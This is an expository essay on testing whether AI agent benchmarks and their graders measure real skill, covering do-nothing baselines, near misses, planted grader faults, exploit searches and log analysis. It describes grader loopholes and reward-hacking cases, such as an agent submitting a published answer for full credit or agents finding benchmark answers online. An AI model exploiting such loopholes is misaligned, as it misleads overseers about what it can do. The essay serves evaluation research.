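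Kshirsagar and Rypkema don't count any success in under a second, and they report all results over the remaining 195 scenes. They also watched the recording of every success they claimed. The one-second cutoff works here because the same five scenes appeared in every evaluation they kept, and every failure ran for the full 15 seconds. If a fast policy could really finish a task within a second, a designer would do better to run a motionless policy once and exclude the scenes it passes. The task comes with a published benchmark, but the benchmark's paper reports no results for this task, so the fault doesn't affect that paper's results.

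Excluding cases is the right fix for the robot's five scenes, because every policy passed them and they therefore gave no information about any policy. τ-bench should keep its impossible requests, because agents often fail by granting them, and an airline would want to know which agents do.

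## Harder tests of the grader: near-miss solutions, planted faults and exploit searches

A grader that fails an agent for doing nothing may still pass one that does most of the job but gets it wrong. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel et al., 2026) leaves empty submissions out of its checks of the grader because they "do not test realistic agent failure modes". Its 212 tasks ask agents to change the software around a machine-learning model, such as the code that checks its data or serves its predictions. The agents' results support this reasoning. More than half of the failures of Codex, the best agent, came from code that did the wrong thing, and only 3% came from syntax errors.

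For each task, the team generates a reference patch and a *plausible buggy baseline*, a reasonable-looking but incomplete attempt. The baseline might add the requested function without validating its input, or add a release check that can never fail. The team then generates tests for both the new behaviour and the existing behaviour that must be preserved. It accepts a task only if the reference passes every test and the buggy patch fails at least one new test for the intended reason. A patch that crashed on a missing import would fail almost any test, so its failure would not be evidence that the grader works. The team rejected five candidate tasks, mostly because the reference was unreliable or the tests didn't separate the two patches.

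One buggy patch per task is a small sample of the possible mistakes, and the tests were written after the bug they have to catch. A manual audit gives better evidence of coverage. Annotators compared the new tests for ten random tasks with the written requirements. They judged that the tests covered all the requirements for nine tasks and estimated about 85% coverage for the tenth.

Despite this objection, an empty submission is worth running because it costs almost nothing to run and catches other faults. For example, one of MLOps-Bench's own secondary scores is the share of tests passed. Of the 1,299 tests in the evaluation set, 736 check that existing behaviour still works, so an empty patch passes them. If the score counts all 1,299 tests, as it appears to, an empty patch gets at least 57%. Five of the six agents scored lower, between 31% and 53%.

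The acceptance rule doesn't guarantee that an empty patch scores zero, even though the main score requires every test to pass. If the buggy patch introduces a fault of its own, a test for that fault could fail on the buggy patch and pass on the untouched code.

### Four kinds of candidate

A designer can use both checks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a system in which a language model writes graders, and they needed trustworthy verdicts to compare those graders with. They therefore tested the official graders of several benchmarks on solutions whose correctness they already knew. For a help-desk ticket that calls for a $40 refund, the four kinds of solution would look like this:

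- The reference looks up the order and pays $40. It should pass.
- The no-op does nothing and should fail.
- An *equivalent* solution differs harmlessly from the reference, for example by looking up the order twice. It should pass.
- A *near miss* is almost right, for example paying $41, and should fail.

A grader that checks only whether the customer received a payment would reject the no-op but wrongly accept the near miss. A grader that accepts only exact copies of the reference would wrongly reject the equivalent solution but judge all the others correctly.

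On τ²-bench, a script made near misses by deleting one action from the reference's list or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. It made equivalents by adding something harmless, such as an extra read-only call. When a verdict contradicted the intended label, the team decided by hand whether the candidate or the grader was at fault. The team also deleted checks from the grader one at a time to confirm that each deletion changed at least one candidate's verdict.

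A grader has *full power* on a task if it accepts the reference and both equivalents and rejects the no-op and every near miss. τ²-bench's grader had full power on 89 of the 146 airline and banking tasks. On another 33, it rejected the no-op but accepted at least one near miss. It rejected an average of 53% of the near misses on each of those 33 tasks. It never rejected an equivalent.

The remaining 24 are airline tasks whose reference solution makes no change to the database. On 23 of them the grader requires no particular text either, so an idle agent gets full marks. If the set includes the usual 50 airline tasks, an idle agent scores about 46% on this release, up from 38% on the original τ-bench. The near misses therefore exposed 33 faulty tasks that an idle run would have missed, and the idle run exposed 23 others.

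### Altered solutions that are still right

Zhang and colleagues also tested Terminal-Bench, which gives agents command-line tasks, and TB-Science, its scientific research counterpart. They got the reference to pass on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks and 39 TB-Science tasks, and the no-op failed on all 72. They then altered the references without looking at the tests. Some alterations cut off the last quarter of the script or removed its last effective line. Others damaged one output file, for instance by multiplying a number by 1.1 or deleting a field.

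| | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Altered solutions | 133 | 146 |
| Rejected by the official tests | 89 | 100 |
| Accepted by the official tests | 44 | 46 |
| – identical to the reference in effect | 15 | 18 |
| – different, but met every requirement | 19 | 23 |
| – wrong, so a real grader error | 10 | 5 |

The tests accepted about a third of the altered solutions on each benchmark, but many of these were still correct. In some, the change had only removed a message printed to the screen. In a TB-Science task about locating damage in a plate, changing "less than or equal to zero" to "less than zero" left the program correct. If every rejected solution was wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong solutions (10%) on Terminal-Bench and 5 of 105 (5%) on TB-Science. These errors affected six Terminal-Bench tasks and three TB-Science tasks.

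An undetected alteration is weak evidence against a grader until someone has checked that the result is wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) planted 17,857 errors in tasks for agents that operate computer programs, and 5,929 of them (33%) went undetected. That would be a very poor result if all the undetected errors mattered, but the count alone doesn't show how many did.

The same doubt applies to a result for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. On 36 of 106 tasks, its graders gave full marks to a reference patch with one block of changes removed. Zhang and colleagues treat such a patch as incomplete by construction. When they removed single lines instead, at least one patch passed on 50 tasks. On at least 18 of those, the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so some of the missing blocks may be harmless too.

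### Choosing which mistakes to plant

A grader can look perfect because the planted mistakes are ones it catches easily. On 138 of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the tests rejected an empty patch and, where one could be made, a copy of the reference patch with a line deleted. (Verdicts on the other two tasks changed between runs.) Yet Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit which found that the tests for 26 of the benchmark's 500 tasks accepted wrong patches. Deleting a line probably doesn't produce the kind of mistake those tests miss.

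Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, read the graders' source code and then edited correct runs by hand. Runs with missing steps or wrong values never produced a false pass, and every confirmed false pass contained an unrequested extra change. AppWorld's tests accepted a duplicate entry in all six tasks built from two templates. WorkArena's form grader, when called once after submission, accepted all 36 runs that filled in an additional field. Adding one check per AppWorld template on the number of entries caught all six duplicates and still passed every correct run.

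When a task allows some tolerance, the designer can plant errors just inside and just outside the limit. In MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, a language-model judge is instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the truth. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge rejected values 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks and accepted values 6% off on 40. It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when they gave it the same answer twice.

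Even a large set of planted mistakes covers only the kinds its designer chose. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a grader rejected all 28,808 invalid outputs and accepted all 7,065 valid ones close to the tolerance limit. In another audit, which covered 1,200 cases, the grader's verdict differed from the intended label nine times.

Graders written by language models tend to make the opposite error and reject correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's graders rejected the no-op on 97% of tasks but accepted the reference solution on only 45%. Some model-written graders were too lenient, though. For the plate task, one language model without Veritas's additions wrote a grader that checked only whether the answer was a point on the plate. It accepted the placeholder program supplied with the task, which always gives the centre as its answer.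 The official tests specifically check for that constant answer.

### Planting faults in the grader

A designer can also break the grader on purpose and see whether the checks raise an alarm. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, did this on three targets: τ-bench's retail grading, its airline grading and a synthetic environment. The first two share the same code, so they are not independent tests. Chen used eight checks:

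| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Clean | Grading leaves the database unchanged |
| Repeat | Grading a run twice gives the same verdict and the same state |
| Order | The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which runs are scored |
| Crash | If grading fails midway, the grader restores the database and reports the error |
| Ending | After the session, the database is still as the agent left it |
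| Idle | A run that does nothing, or only says the right words, fails |
| Reference | The reference solution passes |
| Spelling | An accepted alternative spelling passes |

Chen then planted seven kinds of defect, one at a time. The last column of the table below shows whether removing one check would have let a defect through.

| Planted defect | Checks that raised an alarm | Check that couldn't be spared |
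|---|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | Clean, repeat, crash, ending, idle, reference | Idle |
| Restores the database only if grading succeeds | Clean, repeat, crash, ending, reference, spelling | Crash |
| Fails to restore the list of recorded actions | Clean, repeat, crash, ending | None |
| Gives verdicts that depend on scoring order | Order | Order |
| Passes everything | Idle | Idle |
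| Ignores the database | Idle | Idle |
| Matches text too strictly | Spelling | Spelling |

Each defect came in several versions, making 63 combinations of version and target. Chen could show that the defect changed the grader's behaviour in 57 of these, and the checks caught 54 of the 57. The three misses were all the same version, one on each target, in which the grader hides its own crash. The crash check recorded these cases as "not applicable" because the defect had removed the error that the check looks for.

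The idle check alone caught 15 of the combinations, more than any other check caught on its own. An idle run detects several kinds of grader failure, even though it may not resemble how agents fail.

Chen also found a real fault in τ-bench's grader. To find the correct final state, the grader resets the database and carries out the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. Its verdict is still correct, and τ-bench's own software is unaffected because it doesn't read the database again. However, Chen's software scored each run separately after the session ended, when the database held the reference solution's changes, not the agent's.

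The recorded success rate across 4,320 runs was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed every agent's recorded actions on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool outputs exactly, which is good evidence that the correction is sound. The four agents' success rates dropped by 24.0 to 33.6 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash moved from first place to third. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would have passed the database comparison, so running one such agent through this software could have revealed the fault before the 4,320 runs began.

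*VerifierBench* (2026) applies a similar test to its own cases, requiring at least one case to get a different verdict when one check in a grader is changed. Its quality checks also removed all 37 tasks taken from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

The main objection to planted faults, given in *Auditing the Audit* (2026), is that the designer must already know what to plant. Chen wrote every defect in the study, so the detection rate of 54 out of 57 doesn't measure how well the method finds unknown faults. The method also needs access to the correct final state. Chen couldn't reconstruct that state for a second benchmark from outside the benchmark's own software, and so got no detection rate there.

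### Searching for shortcuts

An exploit search looks for any way to earn points without doing the task. It is meant to find new loopholes, whereas StoreBench's exploiter script tries ones that its designers already know.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the graders of 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task. This produced 723 suspected faults. They then used a second model to try to refute them, and 158 survived. The team ran counterexamples for 70 of these and confirmed 36 faults, which affected 27 tasks. Most of the other counterexamples were inconclusive because the reference itself didn't get full marks. Some graders compared totals without checking the records behind them, and one looked for certain text in a program without running it. Another didn't penalise false positives, the same weakness that lets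 an agent score well by escalating everything.

Shao and colleagues examined all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work, and found that 24 had a flaw affecting the score.

| Where the flaw lies | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring process | 11 | Timed trials reuse the same input |
| Hidden information | 8 | The agent's workspace contains the test answers |
| Public answers | 4 | The best solution is already published |
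| Predictable task construction | 1 | The data follow a fixed pattern |
| No flaw found | 12 | |

These figures count opportunities, though the paper's abstract describes them as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking". Agents did use some of the shortcuts. In one task, an agent that was supposed to search for an efficient sorting method submitted the published optimum and got full credit. In other tasks, one agent wrote a real sorting program even though the timing test reused its input, and another ignored reference values it could have read. One of the 24 flaws could only lower a score, by forcing it to zero whatever the agent did.

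Shao and colleagues argue that a benchmark's validity can't depend on current agents not taking a shortcut. A stronger model might find one that earlier models missed, and training on the score would reward a model for using it. This is a good argument for repairing all 24 tasks but a weaker one for discarding existing scores, because an agent that genuinely solved a task earned its points. Keeping such a score requires a record showing that the solution was genuine.

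### Reading the logs

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for analysing agents' logs routinely. A log contains the agent's instructions, its actions, the results it saw and the grader's decision. Logs can reveal behaviour nobody planned for, such as agents finding a benchmark's answers online.

They recommend choosing a specific question, making sure the logs contain what is needed to answer it, and checking a model's labels against human ones. The analyst should then compare how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs, because cheating that occurs only in failing runs doesn't inflate an agent's score.

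A case study of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The search started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average chance of passing a task five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%.

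Half the tasks in the set are faulty, so the averages imply a success rate of only about 1.6% on them. Dropping those 25 tasks therefore nearly doubles the average automatically. Kirgis and colleagues describe the increase as capability that the benchmark had hidden, but it doesn't show that the agents could do repaired versions of the tasks.

The analysis also couldn't have found the do-nothing fault, where a task passes an agent that did no work, because the model judges had instructions to stop if a run had passed. They could only find tasks that unfairly failed an agent. Reading a sample of successful runs would fix this if somebody had tested a do-nothing agent on at least some of the tasks.

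In the logs of 13 tasks where the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores for repeated success.

Model judges are useful for finding suspicious cases but not for making the final decision on them. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty airline tasks and 12 sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 faulty tasks and 9 sound ones. The human labels are uncertain too, since another team labeled 9 of the 50 tasks differently in its own manual audit. In Shao and colleagues' audit of science questions, the judge caught 29 of 38 runs that had copied a source paper and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones.

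Critics also object that paying a model to read very long logs is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading costs less than running more trials, because the judge reads each log only a few times, whereas an agent must process its growing history at every step. That seems right once the runs exist, but a designer who waits for them has already paid for results that a faulty grader may have spoiled.

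### What each method finds and misses

The τ-bench family shows why one method isn't enough. An idle agent exposed the tasks that reward doing nothing, and near-miss solutions exposed 33 more tasks with incomplete checks. Chen's checks detected a side effect of grading, and the logs revealed errors in the answer keys. The idle run should come first because it takes the least effort. Near misses are the best next step for any benchmark with reference solutions, since they too can be run before any model is tested.

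| Method | Faults it can detect | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing and constant policies | Graders that pass an unchanged state, pass everything or ignore the database | Minutes of computing, no model | Work that is partly done or slightly wrong |
| Near misses and equivalents | Missing checks and checks that are too strict | A reference for each task, plus manual review of unexpected verdicts | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |
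| Faults planted in the grader | Gaps in the designer's own checks | Programming time, no model | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Exploit search | Leaked answers, reused inputs and loose scoring rules | Expert or model time, with many false alarms | Shortcuts that the searcher can't find |
| Log analysis | Wrong answer keys, ambiguous tasks and unexpected behaviour | Completed runs and a judge checked against people | Shortcuts that no tested agent took, and false passes if it covers only failures |

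## What passing a discrimination test shows about validity

Suppose the help desk has passed its discrimination test by a wide margin. The designer would like to conclude that a high score requires judgement about refunds.

A discrimination test can refute the claim that a high score requires judgement, but it can't prove it. If always escalating scores as well as the heuristic, that one result is enough to refute the claim. If it scores far lower, the designer has ruled out only that strategy, and an untested one that needs no judgement may still score well.

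Even a refutation has limits, because a baseline that succeeds with part of the information shows that a shortcut exists, not that models use it (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026). The designer also has to find out why the strategy worked. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines tests in which a judge reads the record of a failed run and names the step where it went wrong. On one set of 34 failed airline runs from τ-bench, a rule that looked only at a step's position could reach 88%. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of τ-bench failures. For the rest, the official answer was set by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up. The positional rules fell to near chance on the confirmed cases alone, so the fault was in the labels.

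### A typing test that passes every check

An environment can rank all the scripts correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the shop gives each agent an hour for 100 tickets, balanced across the three actions, and requires a 50-word note on each ticket. The scripts write their notes instantly. Two human clerks also take the test.

| Agent | Tickets finished | Share of those correct | Score |
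|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Heuristic | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Clerk typing 80 words a minute | 96 | 70% | 67 |
| Clerk typing 40 words a minute | 48 | 95% | 46 |
| Always escalate | 100 | 33% | 33 |
| Do nothing | 0 | – | 0 |

The careful clerk loses to the fast one by more than 20 points. If typing speeds vary by a factor of two or three and accuracy only from 70% to 95%, the test mostly ranks clerks by typing speed. A timed test of language models would have the same problem, because some models generate text much faster than others.

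The discrimination test does not detect this fault because the scripts all type at the same speed and differ only in how they decide. Slowing a heuristic script to 40 words a minute would reveal the fault, because its score would be 38, barely above that of a script that always escalates.

### Experts, novices and grey hair

Psychologists call a comparison between groups that ought to differ a *known-groups* comparison. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of Thurstone and Chave, who validated a scale of attitudes to the church by showing that church members and people who didn't attend church scored differently. If the groups had scored alike, the result would have cast serious doubt on the scale. But attendance is only a rough sign of the attitude the scale was meant to measure.

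Such an attitude is a *construct*, an attribute that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from behaviour. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The network predicts how scores should relate to other measurements. If the predictions hold, researchers can keep their interpretation of the test, but the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

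A difference between groups is one of many predictions researchers can use to check a test's validity. Others concern how scores correlate with other tests and how they change after coaching. Researchers can also watch people take the test. If many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score is no longer clear evidence of weak mathematical skill.

Cook (2015), in *Much ado about differences*, argues that known-groups comparisons add little in medical education, where researchers often support a new exam by showing that experienced doctors outscore trainees. The main problem is confounding. Experienced doctors know more about hearts than trainees do, but they also know more about lungs and have more grey hair, so they would outscore trainees whichever of these the exam measured. Separating the groups is therefore necessary but not sufficient for validity, and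 an exam that fails to do so has a serious problem.

Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, give the extreme example of a test that is meant to measure suturing but measures sterile technique instead. Senior doctors would still outscore students on it, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that it measures suturing.

Cook has three further objections, which concern the use of the results:

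- The study compares people who are far apart, but teachers will use the exam on people who are much alike. Cook cites research on diagnostic tests in which comparing known patients with healthy people overestimated accuracy by a factor of three.
- A difference between two averages doesn't guarantee that the exam will classify individuals correctly.
- Pooling the two groups inflates estimates of reliability.

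The last effect is easy to produce on a leaderboard. Suppose half the entries are scripts averaging 0.10 and half are models averaging 0.70, and all differences within each half are luck, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If every entry runs twice, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.97 across all entries but at zero among the models alone.

Cook and Hatala report that 306 of 417 studies of simulation-based assessments (73%) compared experts with novices, and 138 of those offered no other evidence. Only 128 of the 417 compared scores with a separate measure. For example, *Validating the virtual*, a study of an ultrasound simulator, credits a metric with validity evidence if experts and novices differ significantly on it.

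*Learning to diagnose collaboratively*, a study of a simulation for medical students, concedes that a gap between experts and novices doesn't show what the simulation measures. It argues that the gap does show that the simulation can detect differences between groups, which is enough if researchers use it only to compare teaching methods. This answers Cook's point about individuals but not the one about confounding. If a teaching method only made students quicker with the software, their average score might rise, and the researchers would conclude that the method had improved diagnosis.

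*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* defends the comparison on different grounds. Everyone does well on an easy test, so researchers who test only experts can't tell whether a high score reflects expertise. Cook doesn't object to running such comparisons, only to treating a success as strong evidence, and so would probably agree.

### How far Cook's argument applies to scripts

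Confounding is much less of a problem when comparing two scripts, which differ only in their code, than when comparing experienced doctors with trainees, who differ in many ways that nobody has listed. The designer can also run a controlled experiment by shuffling the order dates that the help desk heuristic reads and changing nothing else. Any fall in the heuristic's score, beyond chance, then comes from the dates. Such a fall shows that the heuristic needs the dates to score well, but not that a model with the same score used them, or that using them amounts to good judgement.

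Passing a discrimination test is also stronger evidence of validity when more faulty tests would have failed it. Experienced doctors will do better than novices on almost any medical exam, even one that measures the wrong skill, so a pass is almost no evidence that the exam is valid. Faulty agent benchmarks do sometimes fail, as τ-bench did against an idle agent, so a pass is better evidence for them.

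Suppose a designer thinks that half of all draft environments are sound and that 95% of sound ones pass. If 90% of unsound drafts also pass, a pass raises the chance that a draft is sound from 50% to only 51%. If the scripts let only 20% of unsound drafts through, a pass raises that chance to 83%. Cook's claim that a pass "adds little" is therefore too pessimistic for a varied set of scripts, though about right for a do-nothing run alone.

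The objection about range is stronger for agents than for doctors. A do-nothing script and a frontier model differ so much in ability that a benchmark can easily separate them and still be useless for choosing between two frontier models.

### Shortcuts that simple baselines miss

Researchers on language understanding had a similar argument in 2019 about the SNLI dataset. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and a model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Earlier studies had found that a model trained on the hypotheses alone did much better than chance, partly because the people who wrote the hypotheses favored certain words for contradictions. Such a model is a *partial-input baseline*. Some researchers then took the failure of these baselines as a sign that a dataset was sound.

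Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two datasets to show that a dataset can contain shortcuts even when a model given only part of the input fails on it. For the first, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with that label. Each hypothesis then appears with all three labels, so a model given only the hypothesis can't get more than one in three right, while a model given both sentences can read the answer from the premise.

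A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so in the second dataset they hid the label in a pair of code words, one in the premise (A, C or E) and one in the hypothesis (B, D or F).

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

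Every row and column contains each label once, so neither word alone helps predict the label. In the version with only these nine pairs, both partial-input baselines score at chance. A model that sees both words can label every pair correctly by memorising the table.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI data. Their classifier was right 88.3% of the time with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". Children near cameras were usually smiling in similar training examples, and the classifier correctly answered "contradiction". This case is less clear-cut than the code words because "camera" is slight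 evidence about whether a child is crying, but the classifier still had no direct information about what the boy was doing.

A second dataset, SWAG, consists of multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers were chosen to defeat a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, still solved it easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this method may produce datasets just hard enough to fool the baselines. A designer who adjusts an environment until every script fails takes the same risk. Keeping a few scripts back until the adjustments are finished would give a fairer test.

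Writing more scripts helps, but Feng and colleagues think nobody can list every possible shortcut. They argue that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a rule-based system that solves the task.

Later work examines the opposite error, assuming that models use every shortcut a baseline finds. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes how Srikanth and Rudinger tested this in 2022 with counterfactuals, altered examples that show whether a model relies on one part of the input. The title of their paper gives the result: *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests judges of failed agent runs in a similar way, moving one cue in a run while leaving the error where it was. A help desk designer could rewrite a ticket in an angrier tone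 and check that the agent's decision stays the same.

A baseline that sees only part of the input may also become skilled as models improve. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave language models the answer choices from multiple-choice questions without the questions. The models significantly beat a constant policy of giving the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models tended to do better. Answering from the choices alone is a stricter baseline than a constant policy, but a strong model might be inferring the missing question from the choices, which takes some skill. *BenchMarker* (2026) likewise finds that what a model's success without the question means depends substantially on how the model achieves it.

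### Four questions behind one gap

A heuristic at 80% and a constant policy at 33% can seem to settle four different questions.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does the score separate skilled agents from unskilled policies? | Varied scripts, searches over simple policies and near-miss solutions |
| Does it separate one skilled agent from another? | Repeated runs of several capable agents |
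| Does it agree with performance in real use? | An independent measure of the same agents doing real work |
| Does it keep its meaning when developers optimise for it? | Training in the environment, then testing elsewhere |

The gap is direct evidence only on the first.

**Skilled agents can all get the same score.** In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), three leading models played Connect Four. Each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random and none of ten against a program that plans by simulating many continuations. The three models can't be ranked by their wins against either opponent, and an opponent of middling strength would be more useful. Ten games is also a small sample. If a model wins none of them, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate still extends to about 28%.

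**Checking whether scores match real-world performance requires data from outside the environment.** Cook recommends testing people similar to those who will take the exam and comparing their scores with an independent measure of the same skill. A shop could do this by testing ten models and having auditors check each one's decisions on real tickets. But ten models would give only a rough estimate, since a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

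A high correlation may also reflect general ability. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that any two benchmarks will correlate because strong models do well on almost all of them. If general ability correlates at 0.8 with both the help desk score and real refund decisions, those two will correlate at 0.64 even if they have nothing else in common. The designer should check that the help desk score predicts refund decisions better than, say, a mathematics score does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls the two requirements *convergent validity*, meaning that tests of the same skill agree, and *discriminant validity*, meaning that tests of different skills can be told apart.

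Performance on an exam can differ greatly from performance in real work. *Gold vs. Translation* cites a 2025 study in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks did not predict performance on real clinical records. Simulated customers add another difficulty because an economic simulation partly creates the behaviour that researchers later attribute to the agent, as *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) notes.

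In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should map the expected relations between skills before they write a benchmark. Such a map is easier to test with language models than with people, because the same model can take many more tests than a person can. Freiesleben prefers this approach to Borsboom's causal account, which requires that the skill exists in the model and causes the differences in scores.

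Freiesleben also finds that Kane's account gives too little guidance on what a skill is. Kane's account asks whether evidence supports each step from a performance to a decision. Cook and Hatala list the steps: from the performance to a score, from that score to performance across the whole test, from the test to real life, and from there to a decision. Freiesleben's complaint seems fair for a broad skill such as reasoning, but Kane's steps are probably more useful for refunds, where the skill is fairly clear, because they show which evidence is missing. A discrimination test mainly supports the first step, from the performance to a score.

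**Optimisation can make a valid score invalid.** Cronbach and Meehl describe how Gulliksen used the effects of coaching to judge a test. If coaching raises both a pupil's test score and their work at school, the test is still a good measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the test score, the test is a poor measure. The same check works for agents. Suppose training in the help desk environment raises a model's score there from 50% to 80%, while its accuracy on real tickets rises from 50% to 52%. The model has mostly learned how to score well in that environment. Comparing fixed scripts could not have predicted this, because the scripts don't learn.

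### How often benchmarks present evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

| What the paper includes | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |
| Comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Human baseline | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
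| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first figure includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, so the share with strong evidence must be lower. The figures are also approximate, because agreement between two reviewers who read the same 46 papers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the agent environments published since.

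Bean and colleagues also warn that when many researchers try to improve scores on a popular benchmark, the methods they keep may be specifically suited to it, even if nobody has trained on its questions. They recommend keeping some tasks private.

Medical educators have relied too much on comparing experts with novices. Zhu and colleagues' audit showed that designers of agent benchmarks have often skipped even that comparison.

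### When a simple script beats strong models

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), language models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The models had 34 tools and could write their own programs. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million, and every model finished below a rule-based script.

The task may be too easy to script, the harness may hinder the models, or the models may lack the skill. More than one of these can be true, and a few extra runs would help distinguish them.

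| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Change the simulator's hidden settings and rerun everything | The script falls below the models | The script's author had fitted it to the simulator |
| Run the same model in another harness | Its score rises sharply | The first harness held it back |
| Give the model the script's rules | It matches the script | It can carry out a good strategy but hadn't found one |
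| Give the model the script's rules | It still loses | It can't carry out the strategy, or the harness prevents it |

**An easy task can't fully explain a model's failure.** In CEO-Bench, a model that recognized that a few rules were enough could have written the script itself. But the script's author may have known things about the simulated customers that the models had to discover. The comparison would be fairer if an outsider wrote a script using only the instructions given to the models.

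Results by category show which parts of a task a script can handle. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tests assistants for public-transport kiosks. Its script calls a route planner, a fare calculator and a submission tool in a fixed order. It scores 77.1 overall, with 93.5 on routes and 91.7 on fares, but only 52.1 on time-dependent cases. The route and fare cases therefore test little beyond calling the tools correctly.

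Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, scored 56.7, below the script. Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, scored 85.7, and all the other ranked models also beat the script, so the harness can't be a general obstacle. Mistral Nemo probably lacks something that the others have. Similarly, in *CausalGame* (2026), which tests 30 models on finding hidden causes, the scores of baselines without a language model overlap only with those of the weaker agents.

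A harness can make a model appear to lack a skill that it never got to use. *Mingbird* (2026) compares a harness for small models with three others. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the other three scored zero in 31 of 54 runs, and 53 of the 54 runs ended within two minutes, although each was allowed 90. Most of the lost points were for work the agent never attempted. In eight runs with one harness, the connection to the model failed, but the software recorded the runs as completed.

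The results come from Mingbird's own developers and cover only small models, so they don't establish that a harness explains the CEO-Bench scores. But they show which failures to look for in the logs: tasks the agent never started, early exits and lost connections.

Human results can also help test whether a benchmark requires inside knowledge of its simulator. In *MerchantBench*, a year-long simulation of an online shop, the best model setup ended with 27.3% of the average net assets of human participants. If those participants had no such knowledge, the task doesn't require it. Their results don't show whether the models did worse because of their judgement or their harness.

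**Measuring what a model knows separately from what it does gives better evidence about skill.** In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) asked models to manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, change randomly. The model sees only symptoms, such as how long ships wait for a berth, and must record each week what it thinks is happening. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

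Two scripts set the scale. The lower one ignores all symptoms and orders up to a fixed level every week:

*S* = *μL* + *zσ*√*L*

Here *μ* is average weekly demand, *L* is the delivery time in weeks, *σ* measures how much demand varies, and *z* sets the safety margin. With demand of 20 units a week, a three-week delivery time, *σ* = 5 and *z* = 1.5, the script would order up to about 73 units.

The upper script receives the same weekly reports as the models. It calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the cheapest of a small set of actions. The reference in *RetailBench* (2026), by contrast, uses information that the models never receive, so a model may fall short of it simply because it lacked that information.

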